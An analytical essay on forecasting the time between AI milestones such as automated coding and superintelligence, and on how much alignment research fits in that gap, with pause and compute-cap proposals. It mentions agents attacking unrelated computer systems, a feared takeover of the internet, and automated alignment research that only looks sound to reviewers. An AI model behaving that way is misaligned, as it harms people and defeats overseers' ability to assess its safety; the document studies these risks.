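Even perfect measurement might leave the gap quite uncertain. Li and colleagues study a model in which improvements to AI software arrive at random. If r is above 1, the waits between improvements get shorter on average, and the software improves without limit in a finite time, as in the smooth version of the model.

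Suppose we know all the parameters, and each improvement doubles software efficiency. With the values from the 17-month example, the standard deviation of the remaining time to the blow-up is 37% of its average, however close the blow-up is, so the error in months shrinks only in proportion to the average time left. If the next doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, the blow-up is 19 months away on average, with a 90% range of 10 to 32 months. Once the next doubling is expected to take only one month, the blow-up is about four months away on average, with a 90% range of two to seven months.

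In the model, each wait for a software improvement is independent of the ones before it. If the parameters are known, the forecast of the gap between two fixed levels of software therefore doesn't change as the first level gets closer. The forecast improves only if we learn more about the parameters. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the gap is 59% of its average for an eightfold gain and 39% for a thousandfold one.

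The amount of unavoidable uncertainty depends on the size of the improvements. If each one raises efficiency by only 1%, chance averages out and the 37% falls to about 4%. If each one raises efficiency tenfold, the 37% rises to 65%. Nobody knows which size is realistic, and Li and colleagues stress that their figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Still, if takeoff depends on a few big advances, its timing could be hard to forecast even with excellent data.

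The average time to the blow-up is infinite because uncertainty about r allows for very long waits. With Li and colleagues' example distribution, there is a 7% chance that the blow-up takes more than ten years even if r is above 1. More data can shrink that chance, but the average stays infinite unless the data completely rule out values just above 1.

The infinite average is a good reason to report medians for the time to the blow-up, but it doesn't imply an infinite expected wait for superintelligence. When r is barely above 1, software keeps doubling at a nearly constant pace, so it reaches any fixed level in a finite time. In the same example, a thousandfold gain takes less than four years on average.

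Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. They consider the easiest case, in which the observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the original pace, and knows how much each improvement would raise the pace if progress were accelerating. To keep the chance of mistaking either kind of growth for the other at or below 5%, the observer must see nine doublings. If progress is accelerating, these take about 17 months on average, and the blow-up is then less than two months away.

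If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs 130 of them but can decide after about seven months, with about ten months left. If the original pace is unknown, Li and colleagues suspect the observer needs about 60% more observations, though they haven't proved this. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations is always enough, because a very weak acceleration looks just like steady growth.

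Real observers see benchmark scores for a handful of models, not every improvement as it arrives. Their measurements may also get worse as SAR approaches. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

However, the nine-doubling minimum applies only to someone who judges by the timing of improvements alone. METR could also ask researchers how much AI was helping them and look at the company's internal records. This evidence could reveal a feedback loop well before the benchmark trend does. People outside the company can't see most of it, so they have to rely on METR's conclusions.

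## Have gap forecasts been steadier than date forecasts?

Gap forecasts would be especially useful if they stayed about the same while date forecasts changed, but so far the record is mixed. On Metaculus, the forecast gap from weak AGI to superintelligence has been steadier than the forecast date of general AI since October 2025. Since late 2024, however, the gap has changed twice as much in proportion to its length. At the AI Futures Project, date forecasts have moved by years in both directions, while one forecaster's gap doubled and another's stayed the same.

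### Two years of revisions on Metaculus

The gaps in this table are medians from casens' question about superintelligence. The dates for weak AGI come from Anthony's question, and those for general AI come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020). The dates for spring 2026 come from copies kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki. Some months in the first column are approximate.

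| Month of forecast | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap from weak AGI to superintelligence | Middle half of gap forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | October 2027 | January 2032 | 42 months | 12 to 142 months |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 | – | – |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | 30 months | 8 to 120 months |
| October 2025 | September 2027 | June 2033 | 33 months | 9 to 135 months |
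| March–April 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | – | – |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28 months | 8 to 117 months |
| November 2026 | – | April 2030 | – | – |

A forecast of a short interval has less room to change than a forecast of a long one, so we should also divide each change by the length of the interval being forecast. For a date forecast, that interval runs from the day of the forecast to the predicted date. For example, a forecast of June 2033 made in October 2025 covers about 92 months.

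| Forecast | Change, October 2025 to July 2026 | As a share | Change, late 2024 to July 2026 | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of weak AGI | 1 month earlier | 3% | 1 month earlier | 3% |
| Date of general AI | 31 months earlier | 34% | 14 months earlier | 16% |
| Gap from weak AGI to superintelligence | 5 months shorter | 14% | 14 months shorter | 33% |

Since October 2025, the forecast date for general AI has moved by more than six times as many months as the forecast gap, and by more than twice as much in percentage terms. But the result depends on the starting point. From late 2024 to July 2026, both moved by 14 months, which was twice as large a relative change for the gap because it was half as long as the time remaining until general AI. Metaculus's forecast of the gap fell by 41% from its September 2024 level of 48 months.

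The forecast date for weak AGI ended almost where it started, but it moved a lot in between. Around December 2024, Metaculus put it at December 2026. In spring 2026, Longterm Wiki's copy of the forecast showed April 2028, sixteen months after the earlier forecast date.

Adding the gap to the weak AGI date gives a rough date for superintelligence. In November 2024 that date was April 2031, and in July 2026 it was January 2030. It moved 15 months earlier, and 14 of those months came from the shorter gap. Someone who updated only the weak AGI date and kept the gap fixed would have missed nearly all of the change.

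### A steady median with a wide range

In July 2025, the middle half of gap forecasts ran from 8 to 120 months, so a revision of a few months is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. The range hasn't narrowed much, and the 75th percentile was 12 times the 25th in November 2024 and 14 times in July 2026. By contrast, the middle half of Metaculus date forecasts for general AI narrowed from almost 16 years in late 2024 to eight and a half years by July 2026.

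One explanation is that people learned a lot about when general AI would arrive but little about what would follow weak AGI. Another is that few people were thinking about the gap. Forecasters posted only four new comments on the gap question between November 2024 and July 2026, but 36 on the general AI question in the eight months after mid-March 2026. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the reasons for an earlier general AI date.

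The wait for a superintelligent oracle looks even steadier. The median forecast was 21 months in September 2024, 20 in November, 19 in early 2025 and 22 in October 2025. But only nine more people forecast it between November 2024 and October 2025. Meanwhile, the 75th percentile fell from 119 months to 98 and then rose to 159, so the crowd's view of the chance of a very long wait changed considerably.

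### Revisions at the AI Futures Project

Lifland and Kokotajlo have published a series of forecasts since April 2025, though not always for the same pair of milestones:

| Month of forecast | Lifland's median for AC | Kokotajlo's median for AC | What they forecast about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2030 (for the superhuman coder) | – | About 1 year from superhuman coder to ASI, in a joint forecast |
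| Early 2026 | Early 2032 | Late 2029 | From full coding automation to ASI, about 2 years for Lifland and 1 year for Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 | Medians for AC and TED-AI both about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August 2026 | January 2030 | November 2027 | Both expect a shorter gap than their model's |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR probably in 2027 | Everyone in the group gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

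Between April 2025 and early 2026, Lifland moved his date for automated coding about 20 months later, which lengthened the original wait by roughly a third. His gap grew by only about 12 months, but that doubled it. Kokotajlo's gap stayed at about a year. Between January and August 2026, both forecasters moved their dates for automated coding about two years earlier, which cut Lifland's wait by a third and Kokotajlo's by half.

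Measuring these revisions from the year in the title of the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, would overstate them. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The April 2026 update is the best example of a date moving while the gap stayed about the same. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved AC earlier because new models could do longer coding tasks and the trend was steeper than they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for the length of task AC must complete with 80% reliability from three years to one year. All of this is evidence about coding, and hardly any of it bears on what happens after coding is automated. TED-AI comes after AC, so it moved by about the same amount, and the gap was steady because the forecasters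 had learned very little about it.

Many of the earlier revisions weren't responses to news about AI either. With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model put the superhuman coder five years later than the old one did. The AI Futures Project attributes two of those years to changing how it modelled help from AI, and about one year each to new estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need. Overall, better modelling changed the group's views more than new evidence did.

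Forecasts can also change just because someone reconsiders them. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one commenter first said they were closer to Kokotajlo on automated coding (AC) and closer to Lifland on superintelligence. After checking the numbers, they found they were close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, with a somewhat earlier date for AC and a somewhat later one for TED-AI. They added that their views weren't very stable on reflection.

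A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make the forecast for AC more certain. It replied that more data should do so on average, but that evidence for a later date could easily make the forecast less certain by spreading the probability over more years. In 2026 the evidence pointed to earlier dates, and Lifland's 80% range for AC shrank from 58 years to about 43. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC was only about three years wide in August. Even so, his median for SAR, which had been about 28 months away, moved at least 12 months earlier by November.

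Mowshowitz saw the same METR report and still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that when progress is exponential, small changes in the acceleration can change the date dramatically. They can also change the gap, so November's dates could move back again, and the gaps could move with them.

### No takeoff gap has resolved

A forecast can be steady without being accurate. If a forecaster wrote down "30 months" in 2024 and never reconsidered it, the forecast would be perfectly steady. Neither AC nor superintelligence has clearly arrived, so nobody knows whether any of these gap forecasts was right.

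Date forecasts have a track record, though it depends on whose forecasts we count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had graded five, and four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Prominent predictions are probably bolder than most. Todd found that nearly everyone except company leaders had expected slower progress than occurred, and suggests that when leaders predict something within six months, it should be expected in six to eighteen. Nobody can work out a similar correction for forecasts of takeoff gaps until at least one gap has ended.

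AI systems might eventually make better gap forecasts than people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It lists conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, among the things still to be tested. Gap forecasts are conditional forecasts that are unusually hard to score.

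### Has AI kept pace with AI 2027?

The AI 2027 scenario is a staged forecast with enough detail to check along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened, and expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
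| A leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | – | Mostly on schedule, perhaps except for the largest training run |

The benchmark had started at 72%, so it made only about a fifth of the predicted progress. Revenue was slightly ahead. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which is where the headline figure of 65% comes from. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Stretching the scenario's one-year takeoff to match makes it last 14 to 21 months, depending only on how we average.

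One of the measures also depends on which prediction it is compared with. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability had grown at 104% of the pace in a central run of the AI 2027 date model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

Multiplying the whole timeline by one number also ignores known changes in the inputs. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly. When they used the AI Futures Model to adjust for this, the forecast takeoff moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030 and lengthened by about six months.

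By August 2026, after adding new data and dropping some old predictions, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Contrary to the scenario, China hadn't merged its AI projects, and AI was much less prominent in a public opinion survey than the group had predicted. AI's help with software research was far behind schedule, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

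Three months later, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. At least one of the estimates was probably badly wrong, since it would be surprising if most of that turnaround had happened in three months. The acceleration from AI is the measure that matters most for the gap, and it has been one of the hardest to grade.

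Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario looks much worse when judged by real work. The task lengths it forecast for AI working with 80% success were 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 111 corresponds to a delay of about 27 months. Naam thinks real-world task lengths have been growing more slowly than the forecasts assume.

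Because all these comparisons cover the period before AI automates coding, they are a better check on the date forecast than on the gap.

### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

AI has already gone from ordinary to outstanding human performance at some skills, so those gaps have known lengths:

| Skill | Around ordinary human level | Around the best human level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
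| Chess | 1967: Mac Hack plays in amateur tournaments | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion | 30 years |
| Go | 1990s: programs play like weak amateurs | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | 2013: AI makes slightly fewer errors than a briefly trained person, who gets 12% wrong | 2015: AI makes fewer errors than a well-trained person, who gets 5% wrong | Just over 1 year |
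| Mathematics | 2023: GPT-4 does well on the maths section of the SAT | 2026: AI solves important open problems | About 3 years |

The image results are for ImageNet, a benchmark in which AI sorts photographs into a thousand categories. AI Forecast Ledger provides an intermediate milestone in mathematics. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A gold medal there is the top standard for school students, and AI went from that level to open research problems in about a year.

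Forecasting may be another skill in which AI crosses the human range quickly. In August 2025 Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish AI agents from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. The following month, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, including first.

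The recent crossings took a year or a few years, while the two board games took decades. Davidson's point about investment may explain the difference, or the reason may be that a general system can apply what it learned in one subject to another. Both reasons apply to AI research, so if we want to estimate how long AI might take to go from an ordinary researcher's level to the best researcher's, one to three years is a better starting point than thirty years. More help from AI would shorten that time further.

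One problem with using these figures for takeoff is that the length of the crossing depends on where we start counting. In 2008 a Go program beat a professional who had given it a nine-stone head start. If we count from that game, the crossing took eight years instead of twenty.

The list also leaves out every skill at which AI has reached an ordinary level but not yet the top level. Some of these unfinished crossings may already be long, and they are still getting longer. Counting only completed crossings therefore makes AI progress seem faster than it is.

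AI may be partway through crossing the human range in research taste. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Anthropic's Opus 5 matches "expert humans" at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Tasks without checkable answers may be harder. AI also crossed the human range in chess and image recognition, but this didn't help much with AI development, so those cases provide no evidence about whether a feedback loop would shorten the gap. All of these crossings also end at about the best human level, while the gap to ASI extends far beyond it.

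### Do early dates come with short gaps?

If dates and gaps are related, a forecaster who changes one should usually change the other. In the AI Futures Model, an early AC tends to come with a short gap. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a report from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses similar reasoning. It found that AI was further along than expected and more useful at a given level of capability, and took this as a reason to expect faster progress for the rest of the year too.

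The Metaculus revisions fit this pattern, but only weakly. The weak AGI date in the first table changed three times between months that also have a gap forecast, and each time the gap moved in the same direction. It shortened by 12 months when the date moved 5 months earlier, lengthened by 3 months when the date moved 5 months later, and shortened by 5 months when the date moved 1 month earlier. Three matches would happen by chance one time in eight. The gap followed the general AI date less consistently. From late 2024 to October 2025, that date moved 17 months later while the gap shortened by about 10 months.

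Revisions like these reflect forecasters' beliefs, which may be wrong about how AI works. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo suspected that a later AC could instead shorten the gap, because companies would have far more chips by then.

Whether he is right depends on why AC is late. If it is late because it needs an enormous training run, the company reaches AC as soon as it can carry out that run, and has little computing power to spare for a bigger one. If AC is late because researchers were missing an idea, the company may already have far more computing power than the new method needs, and can scale the method up at once.

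A late arrival also has a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so the company would have more chips but add to them more slowly. In a rough example of how these effects compete, the next milestone requires 1,000 times more effective compute than AC, ignoring AI's help with research. Computing power grows fourfold a year if AC arrives in 2028, but only 1.5-fold a year if it arrives in 2034. Algorithms get three times more efficient each year in both cases.

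| When AC arrives | Spare computing power the company can use at once | Growth in effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | None | 12-fold a year | 2.8 years |
| 2034 | None | 4.5-fold a year | 4.6 years |
| 2034 | 10 times what AC needed | 4.5-fold a year | 3.1 years |
| 2034 | 100 times what AC needed | 4.5-fold a year | 1.5 years |

In this example, the late gap is shorter than the early one only if the company can immediately use at least 15 times as much computing power as AC needed. That seems possible if a new idea suddenly makes AC work, but unlikely if AC comes from steadily larger training runs. Recent progress looks more like the steady case, which favours the AI Futures Model if AC arrives in the next few years. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if AC still hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s, because what is missing then is more likely to be an idea.

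Someone who moves their AC forecast from 2032 to 2027 without changing the gap is assuming either that the gap doesn't depend on the date or that these effects cancel out. Under the AI Futures Model, the gap should have shortened, while by Kokotajlo's reasoning it could have lengthened.

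## How much time does a gap leave for alignment work?

How much alignment research fits into a gap depends on the gap's length and how much AI speeds up the research. A one-year gap could fit several years' worth of research at the old pace, or little more than one year's worth.

### Which gap matters?

Most of the gaps in earlier sections start at AC or SAR and end at TED-AI or ASI. The useful period for alignment work starts when researchers have AI systems that show the failures they need to study, or that can do some of the research for them. It ends when a misaligned AI could do so much damage that people might not recover.

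The useful period for alignment work has probably already begun. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because there was so little to study. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

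The time for alignment work may also end well before ASI. In summer 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Amodei worried that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz distinguishes several other end points, including an obvious AI takeover and the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. The point of no return matters most for alignment work, but it could pass without anyone noticing.

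The useful period can therefore be longer or shorter than the gap from AC to ASI. Suppose the useful period begins in July 2026, AC arrives in January 2027, and ASI arrives in January 2029. If AI becomes dangerous in July 2027, alignment researchers get one year. If it doesn't become dangerous until ASI, they get two and a half years.

### From calendar time to research time

Let s be the speed-up of alignment research, or how many times faster it goes than it would without AI. Usable progress is the sum of the speed-ups in each month of the gap:

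progress = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

With a constant threefold speed-up, a 12-month gap leaves time for 12 × 3 = 36 months of research at the old pace.

Now suppose half of the work can't go faster, because it has to wait for experiments to finish or for people to judge the results. A project that used to take ten months takes 5 + 5/3 = 6.7 months, so the overall speed-up is only 1.5 and the 12-month gap allows 18 months' worth of research. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take five months, and the gap would allow at most 24 months' worth of research.

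This calculation assumes that the slow steps limit total output. Researchers can get around some delays by running several projects at once, with more chips and reviewers. But if each experiment takes three months and depends on the result of the last, only four fit in a year, however many researchers there are.

The timing of the speed-up also matters. If it rises evenly from 1 to 5 over the year, the total is still 36 months of progress, but only 12 of them come in the first six months. If dangerous AI then arrives six months early, researchers lose two thirds of the progress they expected, compared with half under a constant speed-up. A rising speed-up also means that the most capable AI systems do much of the research, and their own alignment may be the most in doubt.

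### How much alignment research can AI speed up?

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought sorts alignment work by how easily AI could do it. Designing and running experiments suits current AI best. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it involves working out what an aligned system would be and how to measure alignment. He counts benchmark design as conceptual research, since it is often the hardest part of an experimental project. He distinguishes both from the direct work of making a particular system more aligned, for example by preparing its training data.

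AI is already good at some of the experimental work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten measurable failures to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the benchmark scores to improve it. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

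That is impressive, but the experiment compared the quality of the methods, so it doesn't show how large s is. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources, and they didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company might well do next.

They also doubt that the results carry over to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) focuses on such research, which has no clear criteria for success and where human judgment is systematically flawed. Agents that learn to produce research people approve of will tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. A company could then conclude that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of its agents tried to sabotage the research. Tripling the output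 of alignment research might then add little reliable knowledge, and could do harm if the company acts on a mistaken safety assessment.

Some findings may also stop applying as AI improves. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work. But in a June 2026 interview summarised by Reed (2026), he said we lack compelling evidence that the plans will keep working through the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If he is right, a year of research on today's models could be much less useful than a year on the models that come just before the dangerous ones.

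### If capabilities research speeds up more

AI also speeds up capabilities research, which brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose dangerous AI is 36 months of capabilities research away at the old pace. If AI triples the speed of both capabilities and alignment research, the gap shrinks to 12 months, but researchers can do as much alignment work in that time as they would have done in 36 months at the old pace. An equal speed-up therefore doesn't reduce the amount of alignment research, although it leaves less time for anything that AI can't speed up, such as passing laws.

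If capabilities research goes c times as fast and alignment research a times, the gap leaves room for 36 × a/c months of alignment research. In the next table, half of the alignment work can't go faster, and the other half speeds up as much as capabilities research does:

| Speed-up of capabilities research | Length of gap | Speed-up of alignment research | Alignment research at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
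| 1 | 36 months | 1 | 36 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 1.5 | 18 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 1.7 | 10 months |
| 25 | 1.4 months | 1.9 | 3 months |

The last row uses the speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected at SAR. AI then nearly doubles the speed of alignment research, but the gap still leaves time for less than a tenth of the original amount of research.

Capabilities research may well speed up more than alignment research, because companies are trying harder to automate it. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the LessWrong user frmsaul says that companies are automating more and more capabilities tasks that can be scored, and that benchmarks for such tasks already exist. frmsaul wants safety researchers to build more benchmarks of their own, but accepts that people would still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

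But capabilities research also depends on judgment that is hard to automate, as ronbodkin's model assumes. If the same difficulty holds back both kinds of research, the ratio of their speed-ups could stay close to 1. I still expect it to hold back alignment research more, because a company soon notices if a new model is less useful than it hoped, but may not notice that a model only appears to be aligned until the model is powerful enough to do harm.

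### Would a larger share of effort for oversight help?

A company could respond by giving more of its AI labour to oversight, which includes alignment, control and monitoring. In October 2026 Li and colleagues modelled this as a race between capability, A, and oversight, S. AI does all the research on both sides. A fixed share θ (theta) of it goes to oversight and the rest to capabilities:

dA/dt = cA^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

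dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

These are two copies of the idea production function, and the subscript S marks the values for oversight. If λ − β is larger for capabilities research, the ratio S/A falls towards zero as capability approaches the blow-up. If it is larger for oversight research, the ratio grows without limit. The share affects the eventual ratio only if λ − β is exactly equal for both.

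In the 17-month example, λ − β is 0.39 for capabilities research. If oversight research had the same λ of 1.40 but a β of 1.2, its λ − β would be 0.2. Oversight would eventually fall behind capabilities whether it got 5% or 95% of the effort, because the share multiplies the effort by a constant while the difference in exponents keeps compounding.

But this result describes the limit as capability approaches infinity, and AI becomes dangerous at some finite level. Before that, oversight's share of the effort can matter a great deal. In the same example, the blow-up comes after 19 months if oversight gets 10% of the effort and after 44 months if it gets 50%. At 50%, oversight has more time as well as five times the labour. If its λ is 1.40 and its β is 1, it gains about 22 times as much as it would at 10% by the time capability reaches any given level. With a λ of 0.7 for both capability and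 oversight, it still gains about five times as much.

Li and colleagues say their result doesn't show that fixed safety spending is useless. They also note that they only assume S/A measures whether oversight is adequate. They recommend measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder and how well it uses extra labour, as well as how much companies spend on it.

A company could also move a growing share of its AI labour out of capabilities research as AI improves. For the blow-up to become ordinary exponential growth, that share would have to reach 47% by the time AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable. Even then, oversight might fall behind, as it does in an example from Li and colleagues where capability grows exponentially and nearly all the labour ends up in oversight.

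### Which decisions depend on dates, and which on gaps?

Some preparations take a fixed amount of calendar time, so whether they are worth starting depends on when AI becomes dangerous. A two-year programme to train alignment researchers is no help if AI becomes dangerous in one year. The same is true of laws, treaties and better security at AI companies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue for doing much of this work beforehand. They think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, for example about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and the moral status of digital beings. People can't always leave these decisions to future AI, because some challenges will arise, and some opportunities will disappear, before an aligned superintelligence can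 help. Their argument is stronger if the gap is short, because less of the preparation can then wait until the gap begins.

How often a company needs to test its models depends on how fast they improve during the gap. If it tests every six months and progress is three times as fast as before, its models advance by eighteen months' worth of old progress between tests. To keep that to six months' worth, the company has to test every two months. At a speed-up of 25, it has to test about once a week. These intervals are the same whether the gap starts in 2027 or 2035, so it makes sense to tie tests to progress instead of the calendar. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is already tied to progress.

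The gap also determines how quickly an authority must act after a warning. If progress comes in doublings, Li and colleagues' observer recognises the acceleration so late that a regulator who needs three months to order a halt would almost always act after the blow-up. If each improvement is only 1%, the same regulator has plenty of time.

A single policy can depend on both the date of a milestone and the gap between milestones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes letting governments block the training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. The date determines whether legislators can pass such a law in time, while the gap determines how many weeks regulators can spend on each decision.

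### The calls to slow down

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists three requirements for safe AI development. Developers must learn to build more capable systems safely, and they must be able to judge how dangerous a system is and hold back when necessary. In November 2026, several forecasters concluded it was time to hold back.

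Lifland and colleagues wrote that if SAR is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause AI development or slow it substantially. They prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies aren't on track to align a SAR, and that letting a misaligned SAR improve itself would be extremely dangerous. They also expect China could probably steal the method for training it.

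Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, a company that slowed down later might have its most dangerous system stolen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go ahead at full speed.

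Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. That could work if alignment research speeds up enormously, but the table above shows how little time there might be if half of the work can't go faster.

People who want to slow down disagree about how much time they need. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI's help. Such a disagreement could come from different estimates of how much AI speeds up the research. If the remaining problems need ten years of research at the old pace, a threefold speed-up cuts that to a little over three years. But if half of the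 work can't go faster, the problems take at least five years, however much AI speeds up the rest.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a large software intelligence explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. People who expect no takeoff, the third view Cotra describes, have even less reason to pause now. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan in either case. Even if a 10–20% chance is too low to justify an immediate pause, it is high enough to justify making sure a pause is possible.

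Mowshowitz wants plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. He says he hasn't seen a plan that would make a 2027 arrival likely to go well, and he rejects any plan that needs more time. He also rejects plans that assume everything will happen in 2027 and have no fallback. By this standard, alignment organisations should prepare for an emergency next year without closing their training programmes.

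### How much time would slowing down add?

The main proposals limit what companies can use for AI research. The LessWrong users elifland and romeo compare two of them in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. A deployment lag makes the company wait before using new models for AI research, so it has to use older ones in the meantime. The writers slightly prefer the cap but would ideally combine it with the lag, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

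Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to trying 14 days. Lifland estimated the median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer waiting period therefore adds very roughly two months to the gap between SAR and TED-AI. The rest of the delay comes before SAR, but it still helps alignment researchers if their useful period has already begun. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

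A compute cap could add more time. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Some of the computing power could go to safety research instead, which might also speed up alignment research. Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

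A later pause could produce more alignment research than one now. If AI makes this research 1.5 times as fast today, a six-month pause now gives nine months' worth of research at the unaided pace. The same pause would give 30 months' worth once AI makes research five times as fast. That is a good argument for waiting, but only if companies can recognise the right moment, trust the AI that does the research, and keep that AI from being stolen. Christiano doubts that they are ready to do this, so he wants to pause now.

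### Objections to a pause

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first or people to lose its benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely if they slow down. Lifland would pause, then try to negotiate an agreement with China. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

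Another objection is that progress could resume from a worse position after a pause. Anton Leicht makes this argument in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) and prefers pacing, which lets governments adjust the speed of progress as they learn more. A pause could backfire, for example, if companies keep buying chips. Suppose computing power normally grows fourfold a year and effective compute twelvefold. If a company stops research and training for a year but keeps buying chips at the usual rate, it restarts with four times as much computing power. That makes up for nearly seven months of the pause, so dangerous AI is delayed by only about five months.

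Some people worry instead that a pause would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget a technology with such large benefits. She compares the worry to someone on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. The comparison assumes that the danger is already clear, which sceptics such as Erdil dispute.

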